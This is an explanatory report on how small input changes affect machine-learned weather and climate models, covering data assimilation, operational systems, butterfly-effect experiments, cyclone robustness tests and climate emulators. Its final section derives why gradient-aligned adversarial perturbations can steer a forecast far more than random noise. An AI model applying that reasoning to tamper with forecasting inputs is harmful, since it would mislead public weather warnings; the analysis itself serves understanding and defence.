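# How small changes to input data affect machine-learned weather and climate models, and what this means for operational forecasting

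## How does a learned weather model turn observations into a forecast?

A weather forecast starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and calculates how that state will change. Since the 1950s, forecasting centres have done this by numerical weather prediction, in which physics-based models solve the equations of atmospheric motion on large computers. Learned weather models, which forecasters have begun using in the last few years, are neural networks trained on decades of past atmospheric states to predict the next state from the present one, without being given the equations of motion. On many common measures of accuracy, the best learned models now outperform the best physics-based ones while using a small fraction of the computing power, and several forecasting centres run them every day.

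Physics-based and learned weather models both depend on a starting estimate of the atmosphere, called the analysis, which is never exactly right. Instruments have errors, much of the atmosphere goes unmeasured at any moment, and someone could in principle falsify a measurement. Researchers have long studied how much a small change at the start alters the forecast of a physics-based model, but the question is fairly new for learned models. Answering it requires knowing the steps from instrument to warning, because a change can enter at several of them and each later step can shrink or enlarge it.

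### From instruments to the analysis

A forecast starts with measurements from land stations, sea buoys, ships, aircraft, balloons and satellites. *How scientists measure the atmosphere* (Berg, 2026) describes for the German weather service how a weather balloon carries a radiosonde, a small instrument package that records temperature, pressure and humidity at different altitudes. Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that go into the analysis, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). A satellite in polar orbit scans the whole Earth about every 12 hours, while a geostationary one watches a single large region almost continuously. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites run by American agencies, 14 by European agencies and 3 by Chinese agencies.

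Each centre first applies quality control, which removes observations that are plainly wrong. A typical check compares a reading with the background, the centre's previous short forecast for the same place and hour, usually made a few hours ahead. The check discards the reading if the two differ by much more than their usual errors could explain.

What passes the checks goes on to data assimilation, the procedure that combines the new observations with the background to produce the analysis. It is necessary because observations rarely fall on the points of the model's grid and leave large gaps between them. The principle is visible in a single temperature. Let *b* be the background value and *o* the observation, with typical errors σb and σo. The best estimate *a* should lie close to both, and closer to whichever is more reliable, so one looks for the *a* that makes this sum as small as possible:

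(a − b)²/σb² + (a − o)²/σo²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the analysis:

a = b + K(o − b), with K = σb² / (σb² + σo²)

The analysis moves from the background towards the observation by a fraction K of the difference between them. Suppose the background is 20 °C with an error of 1 degree, and a thermometer reads 22 °C with an error of 2 degrees. Then K = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the analysis is 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 20.4 °C. If the two errors are independent, the expected error of the analysis is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.9 degrees, which is slightly smaller than the background's error.

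If the thermometer had wrongly read 24 °C instead of 22 °C, the same calculation would have given an analysis of 20.8 °C instead of 20.4 °C, removing four fifths of the extra error. With the error sizes in this example, observation and background typically differ by about 2.2 degrees, so a difference of 4 is not unusual enough for quality control to reject the reading. Four fifths of any error in the background *b*, however, stays in the analysis. Because the next background is a forecast from this analysis, an error that gets in can persist from one cycle to the next.

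A real forecasting centre solves this problem for a very large number of values at once, so K becomes a matrix. The matrix also spreads the influence of each observation to nearby places and related variables, so a pressure reading can correct the wind estimate nearby. Germany's national weather service, DWD, repeats the procedure every three hours for its global model. This produces a complete grid of temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and other quantities at many heights. Some experimental models skip this step and take observations directly as input, but the operational systems described below start from an analysis.

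### From the analysis to the warning

A learned model takes the analysis and predicts the state of the atmosphere one step later. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* as x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)), where x is the global state, N the neural network and Δt a step of usually 6 to 24 hours. Some models read the two most recent states instead of one. For a longer forecast, the centre repeatedly feeds the output back in as the next input, which is called rollout. A 16-day forecast in 6-hour steps takes 64 passes through the network. Observations enter only at the start. After the first passes, the network works entirely from its own output, so errors in the analysis carry forward and each step adds more.

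Most developers train their models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and generally use about 40 years of it. ECMWF produced ERA5 by running data assimilation over historical observations with one fixed version of its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). *Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) explains that this version dates from 2016. During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the next, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and ERA5. A learned model therefore still depends on physics-based modelling through its training data. The model used to produce ERA5 has a grid spacing of about 31 km, so finer motions are largely missing from that data.

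Many developers then fine-tune the model by continuing its training on recent operational analyses. Operational forecasts start from these analyses, which differ in small systematic ways from ERA5. ECMWF fine-tuned one version of its learned model on operational analyses from January 2016 to January 2023. Developers can also train the model over several rollout steps at once, so that it adapts to its own imperfect output. The American weather service does this out to 72 hours.

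The simplest learned models are deterministic, meaning that the same analysis always gives the same single forecast. Their developers usually train them to minimise the average squared error, which favours forecasts that average the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 20 metres per second or miss it and leave the air calm, a forecast of 20 has an expected squared error of 200. A forecast of 10 has an expected squared error of only 100, so training favours it even though it is certain to be wrong. The Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* describes the result as blurring, a smoothing of cold fronts and tightly wound storm centres.

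To show a range of outcomes, a forecasting centre needs an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly from one another. Traditionally, the centre runs a deterministic model many times from slightly altered analyses. Google's GenCast instead uses a diffusion model, a type of network that produces its output by removing noise. Each forecast step begins with a field of random noise. The network removes part of the noise, guided by the two most recent atmospheric states, and repeats this at ever lower noise levels until a plausible next state remains. Different starting noise gives a different next state, so GenCast can produce as many forecasts as the user wants from one unchanged analysis, but every step needs many passes through the network. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes the centre's own learned ensemble, which also uses randomness but needs only one pass per step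 for each forecast.

After a model runs, the forecast centre corrects known local biases in its output and converts ensembles into probabilities, such as the chance of more than a given number of millimetres of rain in an hour. Forecasters then consult other tools, including software that detects thunderstorm cells and tracks them over the next hours (Hickmann, 2026, training slides for DWD). National authorities decide whether to warn the public. A forecaster may therefore still catch an error in one model's forecast by comparing it with other models and with the radar. This check is less reliable when the forecaster has little time or when the other models share the same faulty initial conditions.

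### Which learned models run in late 2026

ECMWF was the first international centre to put a global learned model into operational service. The deterministic version of its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), called AIFS Single, became operational on 25 February 2025 (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). The ensemble version, AIFS ENS, which produces 51 forecasts per run, followed on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). On 12 May 2026, ECMWF launched second versions of both, together with a new cycle of its physics-based system, the IFS (ECMWF, 2026). The IFS issues its own forecasts and also supplies the analysis from which AIFS starts (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). ECMWF is still developing the IFS and plans its next cycle for the second quarter of 2027 (ECMWF, 2026).

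The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced its Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) in December 2025, according to NOAA's *Change Log*. NOAA built it by fine-tuning GraphCast, a deterministic model from Google DeepMind, partly on NOAA's own analyses. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications* that one 16-day AIGFS forecast uses about 0.3% of the computing resources of the physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS), although on a coarser grid. NOAA upgraded AIGFS to version 1.1 on 27 July 2026, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

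NOAA also runs a learned ensemble of 31 forecasts, AIGEFS. It starts from the physics-based ensemble's altered analyses and uses several sets of network weights to vary the forecasts further. A third system combines both ensembles into 62 forecasts. Wang and colleagues found that the combined system outperforms either ensemble across all major atmospheric fields, though it forecasts hurricane intensity less well than the physics-based ensemble. NOAA still runs the GFS and in spring 2026 was developing a new version.

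DWD's learned model, AICON, began operational runs on 3 September 2025, according to the commercial forecast site weather.us. Its official launch followed on 2 March 2026 (DWD, *Bundesverkehrsminister Patrick Schnieder startet KI-basierte Wettervorhersage des Deutschen Wetterdienstes*, 2026). AICON runs every three hours, on the same schedule as the physics-based model ICON, which it complements.

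Canada instead uses a hybrid of a learned model and a physics-based model. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) announced on 27 May 2026 that it had become operational. The learned model, GEML, nudges the large-scale patterns of the physics-based model towards its own forecast. The physics-based model still computes the smaller patterns that matter for heavy rain and the many variables that GEML does not predict. An error in GEML's large-scale forecast would therefore reach the public through the physics-based model's forecast.

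The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute have developed a learned model called FastNet, which starts from the state that the physics-based Unified Model provides. The Met Office publishes a picture of FastNet's output every day, but its *Artificial Intelligence for Numerical Weather Prediction* calls this a non-operational trial, for research only.

As of late 2026, no major centre named here relies on a learned model alone for its forecasts, and ECMWF, NOAA, DWD and the Met Office all start their learned models from an analysis made with a physics-based model. In May 2026 ECMWF stopped running four of the best-known research models in real time: Pangu-Weather (from Huawei), GraphCast, Aurora (Microsoft) and FourCastNet (Nvidia). Much of the research on input changes uses such models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather, and Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast. Applying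 their results to AIFS or AICON is a reasonable inference from the models' similar designs, but not a measurement.

### Three kinds of change to the input

A perturbation is any small change to a model's input, and its size alone is a poor guide to its effect. Random errors follow no pattern related to the forecast. One thermometer may read slightly high and the next slightly low, regardless of where a storm will go. Researchers imitate these errors by adding small random numbers to the analysis, then compare the resulting forecasts. Most learned models amplify such noise more slowly than physics-based models do.

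Structured natural error has a common cause, so it shifts values in the same direction across a whole region or in several variables at once. A satellite instrument that drifts out of calibration produces this kind of error, and a change in the assimilation system can too. ECMWF measured the effect of such a change before its May 2026 upgrade. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started six models, including the IFS, from both the old and new versions of the analysis over two months of early 2026. They scored the upper-air forecasts against the matching analysis and the surface forecasts against station reports. With the new cycle, the physics-based forecasts improved, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet hardly changed, and GraphCast, Aurora and the AIFS version then in service became less accurate.

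The three models whose forecasts got worse were the fine-tuned ones, which had adapted most closely to the old analysis. GraphCast's forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, possibly because the new cycle treats sea ice differently. Clare and colleagues report that AIFS's errors in temperature at 2 metres above the ground rose by up to 20%, until ECMWF fine-tuned the model again with data from the new cycle. No one had tampered with the data, and the new system improved the IFS's own scores, but its analyses differed from those the fine-tuned models had adapted to.

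An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that someone calculates to push the forecast towards a chosen result. Imgrund and colleagues state this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the change δ to the analysis X that minimises A(f(X + δ)), where f is the forecasting model and A measures how far a forecast lies from the one the attacker wants. To keep δ inconspicuous, for every variable it must average zero and its standard deviation must stay below a small limit ε. Random noise can also meet both conditions, but the attacker arranges the values of δ using the model's gradient, which is the list of how much a chosen forecast quantity changes for a small change in each input value.

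Researchers have developed such attacks, but nobody has yet observed one in an operational system, according to *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for an EU programme that ECMWF helps to run. The paper adds that an attack would take substantial expertise and sustained effort.

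## Do learned models amplify small random errors?

Although the atmosphere is chaotic, most learned models amplify small random errors in their starting analysis far more slowly than physics-based models do. Researchers see this when they start each kind of model from nearly identical analyses and compare how quickly the forecasts drift apart. The difference is very large for tiny errors and modest for errors as large as those in today's analyses, because tiny and large errors grow in different ways in the real atmosphere.

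### The butterfly effect and how to measure it

Errors of the size found in today's analyses grow mainly within large weather systems such as lows and jet streams. They double roughly once a day, whatever their size. If all errors grew like this, every halving of the initial error would add about a day of useful forecast, and good enough instruments would let us forecast months ahead.

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that reducing initial errors cannot extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Using a simplified model of turbulence, he showed that errors on the smallest scales grow very fast and spread to larger scales, until even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks. Smaller initial errors grow faster at first, so each halving of the error extends the forecast by less time. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. Popular accounts often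 use the term for any sensitivity to the starting state, which a chaotic system can have without the faster growth of smaller errors that Lorenz described.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe error growth in three stages. A tiny error first grows where air is rising and rain is forming, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two almost identical forecasts no longer match. Waves in the air and outflow from the cloud tops then carry the differences outwards. In the third stage, the differences grow within the large weather systems like any other error. Today's analysis errors are so large that they start in the third stage. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would begin to dominate if these errors fell to about a tenth of their present size.

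The usual measure of this growth is difference kinetic energy (DKE), the spread of winds across an ensemble. At each grid point one takes the west–east wind *u* and the south–north wind *v* in every forecast and adds their variances:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Suppose five forecasts give a west wind of 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 metres per second and agree on the other component. The west wind has a variance of 2.5 and the other component adds nothing, so the DKE is 2.5 metres squared per second squared. Researchers average DKE over the globe, usually at a height of about 9 km, where the jet streams blow. Some halve the sum of the two variances, which changes the numbers but not the rate of growth. Because DKE is a squared quantity, shrinking the initial differences a thousandfold shrinks the initial DKE a millionfold. DKE measures how much forecasts differ from one another, not how accurate they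 are.

### Pangu-Weather against ICON

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, the German physics-based model. They started both models from five slightly different versions of ECMWF's analysis for 26 June 2021, a date chosen because thunderstorms were developing over North America. The differences came from ECMWF's estimate of its analysis error, which the centre obtains by running data assimilation many times with altered observations. Selz and Craig ran one experiment with these differences at full size and another with them reduced to a thousandth. They ran ICON on a 20 km grid for both, and repeated the experiment with the reduced differences on a 2.5 km grid, which is fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. The 2.5 km experiment took 1.3 million processor-core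 hours, while each Pangu-Weather experiment took 16.

With full-size perturbations, the two models behaved similarly. ICON's DKE grew at a rate of 1.7 per day, so the wind differences doubled about every 20 hours. Pangu-Weather's DKE fell during the first day and then grew at 2.2 per day. After three days, Pangu-Weather's DKE was about half as large as ICON's, and the spread appeared in broadly similar regions in both models.

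When the initial differences were tiny, DKE in the 2.5 km ICON forecasts rose about 100,000-fold within 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather it rose only 3.1-fold in three days, slightly more than the 2.3-fold rise in its experiment with full-size differences, and ended about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's. Wind speeds differed roughly 300 times less between Pangu-Weather's forecasts than between ICON's.

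The maps of the spread support the same conclusion. In Pangu-Weather, full-size and tiny errors produced similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.74. In ICON the correlation was only 0.21, because different processes drive the growth in the two cases. Tiny errors in Pangu-Weather therefore behaved like scaled-down versions of large ones. If this were true of the atmosphere, there would be no limit to how far ahead it could be forecast.

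### Other designs, and a misleading effect of the hardware

Pangu-Weather might have been an exception, so Selz and Craig repeated the test in 2026 with six learned models: Pangu-Weather, Aurora, the second version of FourCastNet, GraphCast, GenCast and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM, a Google model, solves the equations of large-scale air flow and uses a neural network only for small-scale processes such as cloud formation. They used the same random noise in all five GenCast forecasts, so any differences between them had to come from the analysis. They also ran ICON on grids of 20, 40 and 80 km, because learned models produce smoother fields than their grid spacing suggests. On the 80 km grid, ICON is about as smooth as most of the learned models.

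Small errors grew slowly from the start in Pangu-Weather and Aurora. In GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM they grew faster at first, which resembled a butterfly effect. Learned models normally run on graphics processors (GPUs), which often round numbers more coarsely than ordinary processors (CPUs) and can give slightly different results in identical runs. When Selz and Craig used CPUs instead, the fast growth disappeared in FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, and GraphCast's spread fell to about a fifth of its GPU value. They could not run GenCast on a CPU.

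Rounding error is normally harmless, but here it was larger than the tiny differences under study and acted as a second, accidental perturbation. The resulting spread in these models covered the globe fairly evenly, whereas in ICON the spread appeared where rain was falling, as expected from the physics. At small scales, the spread in these models also stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level that a physical error would reach.

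Selz and Craig then tested whether each model implies a limit to predictability by making 45-day forecasts with ten sizes of initial difference, from full size down to a thousandth of that. They treated a forecast as useless once DKE reached 25% of the level at which it stops growing in ICON.

| Model and processor | Growth of tiny errors in the first 12 hours | Implied limit to predictability |
|---|---|---|
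| ICON, 20 to 80 km grids | Fast, mostly in areas of rain | 12 to 13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora; FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs | Slow, as for large errors | None |
| GraphCast on GPUs | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast on CPUs; NeuralGCM on GPUs | Faster than for large errors, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on GPUs | Slightly faster than for large errors, from numerical noise | Signs of one only at the very smallest errors |

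After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in every model, including ICON. The learned models therefore reproduce the ordinary growth of errors within large weather systems and miss only the fast early growth. Both papers used one starting date and ensembles of five forecasts, although each forecast covers the whole globe and so includes many kinds of weather.

### Forecasts of the past

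Hassanzadeh and colleagues used more starting dates, one in each month of 2020 and 2021, and ran 16 forecasts from each. They found the same slow growth and looked for its cause, partly by training networks to predict yesterday's atmosphere from today's, which they call backcasting. Developers can train a learned model to do this just by swapping the inputs and targets.

Running a simulation backwards in time should be practically impossible for a physical system with friction and mixing. For example, when heat spreads along a metal bar, a temperature ripple with wavenumber *k* (larger for more closely spaced ripples) shrinks over time by the factor exp(−κk²t), where κ measures how well the bar conducts heat. If the calculation is run backwards, the same ripple grows by exp(+κk²t). The finest ripples grow fastest, so even a tiny rounding error overwhelms the result.

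The learned backcasts did not blow up in this way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues judged them by how well they predicted the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, using the anomaly correlation, which compares predicted and actual departures from normal for the date. By convention, a forecast counts as skilful while this correlation is above 0.6. A network they trained on ERA5 stayed skilful for 9.1 days forwards and 6.5 days backwards. Small differences between starting states also grew at nearly the same rate in both directions, although theory predicts explosive growth backwards.

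These networks are still chaotic. Two forecasts from different initial conditions move apart exponentially, but the rate does not rise as the initial difference shrinks. The same is true of Lorenz's 1963 system of three equations, the standard example of chaos. That system lacks the butterfly effect because it has no small scales from which errors could spread.

### An experiment with complete data

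Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that the cause is the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They call this omission coarse-graining. Nobody has a complete record of the atmosphere, so they tested the idea on an artificial system for which complete data exist.

The two-scale Lorenz 96 system has 8 slow variables X, which stand for large weather patterns, arranged in a ring. Each is linked to 32 fast variables Y, which stand for small-scale processes such as convection. With the parameters that Hassanzadeh and colleagues chose, the equations are:

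dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Y₁ + … + Y₃₂)

dYⱼ/dt = −100 Yⱼ₊₁(Yⱼ₊₂ − Yⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yⱼ + Xᵢ

The product terms pass energy between neighbouring variables. The terms −X and −10Y act as friction, and the constant 20 drives the system. The last term in each equation links the two scales, so an error in a fast variable soon reaches the slow ones.

The team trained twelve networks with the same design on data from this system, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only the slow variables and others received both kinds. The interval between successive states was 1, 5 or 10 steps of the numerical solver. By the usual conversion to atmospheric time, ten solver steps correspond to about 6 hours, a common time step in learned weather models.

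The networks given the least information, only the slow variables at ten-step intervals, behaved like the real learned weather models. They forecast well, could also predict the past, and showed no butterfly effect. The networks given complete data behaved like the equations, in that tiny errors grew rapidly and backcasts diverged. Their forecasts of the slow variables were also about seven times worse.

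Errors in the fast variables limit how well a network can forecast the slow ones. A network trained on the slow variables alone forecasts them better than one trained on both, because it learns the average effect of the fast variables without tracking each of them and so avoids their rapidly growing errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured how quickly an infinitesimal error in the slow variables grows. In the network with the least information, the rate was about an eighth of the true one. They argue that the same mechanism explains much of the unexpected accuracy of learned weather models.

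### Shorter steps in Pangu-Weather

Pangu-Weather allows a similar test because its developers released four separately trained networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Developers and researchers normally use the shorter steps only to fill in the hours between longer ones, since accuracy falls as the step shrinks, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each network continuously on its own.

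With Pangu-Weather's 24-hour step, small errors grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. With the 1-hour step, the smallest errors grew fastest, starting at small scales and spreading to larger ones, and the error-growth curve approached ICON's. Skilful lead time fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour step to 2.0 days with the 1-hour step. Ordinary forecasts depend on the 24-hour network, so the 2.0-day figure does not describe Pangu-Weather in normal use.

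Part of this loss may simply come from the error that each pass through a network adds. The 24-hour network needs about nine passes to reach its limit of 9.3 days, while the 1-hour network makes 48 passes in two days. The Lorenz 96 experiments suggest that extra passes alone do not create butterfly-like growth, since networks given only the slow variables lacked it even at the shortest step. The Pangu-Weather experiment cannot separate the effect of this added error from that of butterfly-like growth.

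Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have restored the real butterfly effect. The 1-hour network produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and the fastest growth did not always occur where rain was falling. The network could also become unstable near the poles, so they excluded latitudes beyond 60° from the DKE calculation.

### Which explanation fits best?

Three results count against the explanation that learned models lack the butterfly effect because training them to minimise average error blurs small differences. All twelve Lorenz 96 networks were trained to minimise the same squared error, yet those with complete data still showed rapid error growth. Diffusion models also lack the butterfly effect, even though they produce sharp forecasts. ICON still showed fast early growth on its 80 km grid, so smoothness alone does not remove the effect.

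Selz and Craig consider errors in the analyses used for training a more important cause of the slow error growth. Each analysis differs from the true atmosphere by about a thousand times the size of the perturbations in their experiments, so a network cannot learn from such data what a tiny difference does. The best it can do is give almost the same forecast for two almost identical inputs. On this view, slow growth is the expected result of good training on imperfect data. That would explain why even NeuralGCM, which solves equations for the large-scale flow, shows it.

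To test whether analysis errors cause the slow growth, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks on output from PlaSim, a simplified climate model. This output involves no observations or data assimilation, so it contains no analysis errors. The networks still lacked the butterfly effect, although PlaSim has it. The slow growth can therefore occur without analysis errors, but they could still contribute to it in models trained on ERA5, which is coarse and also contains analysis errors.

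Numerical precision explains why some learned models appear to have a butterfly effect, but not why the others lack one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran all their main experiments at the same, higher precision and checked that identical starting conditions gave identical forecasts. When they lowered the precision, differences between forecasts grew noticeably faster, as in Selz and Craig's GPU experiments.

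Coarse training data is the best-supported explanation so far, though the clearest evidence comes from a system with 264 variables. Training a full weather model on a long, very detailed global simulation would be a stronger test. Selz and Craig doubt that this is practical, and even if it were, the model would also learn the simulation's faults.

The missing butterfly effect seems to do little harm to everyday forecasts. Sidik explains in *AI Meets Its Match* that measurement errors are still so large that the effect hardly matters by comparison. Selz and Craig agree but name possible exceptions, such as widespread thunderstorms over North America, or a tropical cyclone that moves into the middle latitudes and disturbs the weather downstream.

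### Random noise and real storms

A global average can hide a large error in a single storm, so tests on individual cyclones are a useful check. Only a few such tests exist, and most cover one model or one event.

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the original FourCastNet with independent Gaussian noise (scale factor 0.3) added to every value in the analysis. The average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the forecast without noise. This is weak evidence about any single forecast, because deviations in opposite directions cancel in an average.

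Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) studied one storm in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*. They started the model from the ERA5 state for 13 September 2018, the day before Florence reached North Carolina, and forecast the next 84 hours. They added random noise to each of 73 variables at every grid point. The noise had a standard deviation between 2% and 50% of the variable's own, and they repeated each noise level 30 times.

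Florence's predicted track stayed about as accurate with up to 10% noise as with none. Position errors grew at noise levels of 20% and above, but the storm still moved in roughly the right direction at 50%. The model made Florence too weak and too short-lived at every noise level, including zero, so input noise was not the main cause of those errors.

These results probably make the model look more robust than it is. Noise that is independent at each grid point has almost no large-scale pattern, and a network that smooths its input removes much of it in the first few steps. Real analysis errors extend over whole regions and affect several variables together.

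When Lizerbram and colleagues added noise with a nonzero average, the forecasts became meaningless within a few steps. They suspect the cause is the model's first operation, which subtracts a fixed mean from each variable and divides by a fixed standard deviation. If the whole field has shifted, the network receives values unlike any in its training data. However, the smallest shift they tried was 2% of a variable's mean. For sea-level pressure that is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth, far more than any plausible instrument fault would cause. The change in ECMWF's analyses in 2026 is a better guide to the effect of realistic offsets. Some learned models lost accuracy after that change but did not break down.

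Lizerbram and colleagues also started the model from pure random numbers. After 84 hours, the sea-level pressure map had become smooth and coherent. Surface pressure still looked largely random, and some relative humidity values were still negative, which is physically impossible. A forecaster who looked only at the sea-level pressure map might not notice that the input had been random.

Zhu and An (2026), however, conclude in *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?* that track and intensity forecasts are highly sensitive to small changes in the storm itself, though larger changes are needed in the Atlantic. They used Pangu-Weather to forecast cyclones against average seasonal conditions, and varied each storm's starting position by 50 km or its central pressure by 1 to 3 hPa. The pressure changes produced a meaningful spread between forecasts in the north-west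 Pacific but not in the Atlantic, where the lack of spread would be unusual for a physics-based model. Zhu and An also report that the response to the shifted positions differed from what they expected in both regions, but their conference abstract does not say by how much.

Typhoon Khanun made two sharp turns over the East China Sea and the Pacific in the summer of 2023. *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Leung, 2026), again a conference abstract without figures, reports that Pangu-Weather's track forecasts for Khanun can be sensitive to initial perturbations "under certain conditions". Leung treats whether learned models lack the butterfly effect as an open dispute. Sensitivity in one storm does not settle it, because ordinary chaotic systems are sensitive too. Settling it requires testing whether errors grow faster as the initial perturbation shrinks.

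*Kunyu* (2023), which introduced a learned model of that name, shows similar behaviour with real analyses. From one start, Pangu-Weather forecast that a cyclone would turn once near the Chinese coast. From the analysis 12 hours later, it forecast two turns, which was closer to what happened. GraphCast's forecast changed from a storm that nearly stalled before reaching the coast to one that died out south of Japan. Each new analysis includes half a day of new observations, so the changes between starts were neither random nor necessarily small. A likely reason for the jumps is that surrounding winds steer a cyclone. Where those winds push it in different directions, a slight change in its position or in the winds can determine which way it goes.

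Tests with random noise therefore cannot show how far the worst small change would move a storm's forecast track. For example, *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) found that a perturbation calculated for maximum effect shifted the forecast track of Typhoon Chanthu westwards in FuXi, another learned model.

### Seasonal forecasts and climate emulators

Developers have begun to use learned models for seasonal forecasts and as climate emulators, which are networks that imitate a climate model over years or decades with much less computing. There is little direct evidence on how input errors affect learned models in these uses. Hassanzadeh and colleagues discuss emulators at length but did not test one, and the cyclone experiments cover only days.

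A small error in the initial state should matter less in a climate projection, which estimates averages over many years. In any model, two runs with slightly different starts will have different weather on any given day after a few weeks, but their long-term averages should agree.

Errors that the network itself makes at every step matter more. A ten-year run in 6-hour steps takes about 14,600 passes, compared with 64 for a 16-day forecast. Suppose each pass makes the global mean temperature 0.001 °C too warm, and let *r* be the fraction of the accumulated error that survives a pass. The error then develops as:

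e(n+1) = r × e(n) + 0.001

If *r* is 1, nothing corrects the drift and the run ends about 14.6 °C too warm. If *r* is 0.99, each pass removes 1% of the accumulated error and the drift levels off at 0.1 °C. If *r* is even slightly above 1, the error grows without limit and the run becomes unstable. A bias far too small to notice in a weather forecast can therefore make a long run unusable.

Both outcomes occur in practice. Hassanzadeh and colleagues saw unstable or unphysical states in preliminary long backcasts and near the poles in the 1-hour version of Pangu-Weather. They also cite emulators that closely reproduce the main climate statistics of the detailed simulations they were trained on. Long runs can thus be stable, but a model that runs stably may still respond wrongly to a change absent from its training data.

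Seasonal forecasts have a further problem because users need reliable probabilities. Outcomes given a 30% chance should occur about 30% of the time, which requires the ensemble to have the right spread. If errors grow too slowly, the forecasts stay too close together and look more certain than they should. Learned ensembles can add spread through random draws. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask what the missing butterfly effect means for forecasts several weeks ahead, but their experiments do not answer it.

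Over longer periods, the most important inputs are the forcings, the outside influences that push the climate in one direction. Sea surface temperature is a forcing in many seasonal forecasts and in atmosphere-only models, and carbon dioxide is one in projections over decades. An error in the initial state enters the model once, and its effect on the averages fades. But a model that takes a forcing as an input receives it at every step, so an error in the forcing keeps pushing the result in the same direction.

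The limited evidence on changed climates gives some reason for caution. Lizerbram and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rackow and others, who started Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and AIFS from states typical of a cooler pre-industrial climate, the present climate and a warmer future one. The models still forecast with skill, but their output was biased towards the climate of their training data. Such a bias may be tolerable in a ten-day forecast, but in a climate projection it could hide part of the warming that the user wants to estimate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also point to simplified learned models that failed to respond correctly to changed forcing because their training data left out some variables. They suspect that coarse training data, which helps a forecast a few days ahead, is most harmful in long climate runs.

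## Why can a calculated change do what random noise cannot?

A learned weather model can be insensitive to random noise yet easy to steer with a calculated change, because an attacker can choose changes that all push the forecast the same way. The model takes in millions of values, and each may have only a slight effect on, say, the wind over one city in two days' time. Random noise raises or lowers each value regardless of its effect on the wind, so the effects mostly cancel out. An attacker can raise the values that strengthen the wind and lower those that weaken it, so that the slight effects add up.

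### Adding up millions of small effects

Let *q* be the forecast quantity of interest, such as that wind speed, and let *g* be its gradient, with one entry for each of the *n* input values. If a perturbation δ is small, its effect is close to the sum of the separate effects:

Δq ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ = g·δ

Suppose δ is random noise, independent at every value, with mean zero and standard deviation ε. The variances of independent terms add, so Δq has a variance of ε²(g₁² + … + gₙ²). Its typical size is the square root of this, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

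noise: |Δq| ≈ ε‖g‖

The noise as a whole has a length of about ε√n. An attacker who may use a perturbation of the same length gets the largest possible effect by making it proportional to the gradient, δ = ε√n g/‖g‖. This gives:

calculated change: Δq ≈ ε√n‖g‖

The calculated change is therefore √n times as effective as the noise. Suppose there are 100 inputs, and a one-degree increase in any of them either raises or lowers the wind speed by 0.01 metres per second. Random errors of one degree typically shift the wind speed by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 metres per second. A calculated change of one degree in each input, with every sign chosen to strengthen the wind, shifts it by 0.01 × 100 = 1 metre per second.

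The version of GenCast that Imgrund and colleagues attacked has more than 5 million values in each input state, so an aligned perturbation would have about 2,200 times the effect of random noise of the same length. If the noise shifted the wind by 0.01 metres per second, the aligned perturbation would shift it by about 22 metres per second, provided the linear estimate still held.

An attacker may be able to change only some of the values. If the attacker changes 50,000 of them, or 1% of the total, the ratio is about 220 compared with noise in the same 50,000 values. If those values are a random selection, the ratio is only about 22 compared with noise of the same strength in all 5 million values, because the noise then changes many more values. An attacker who can choose the most sensitive values will achieve a higher ratio.

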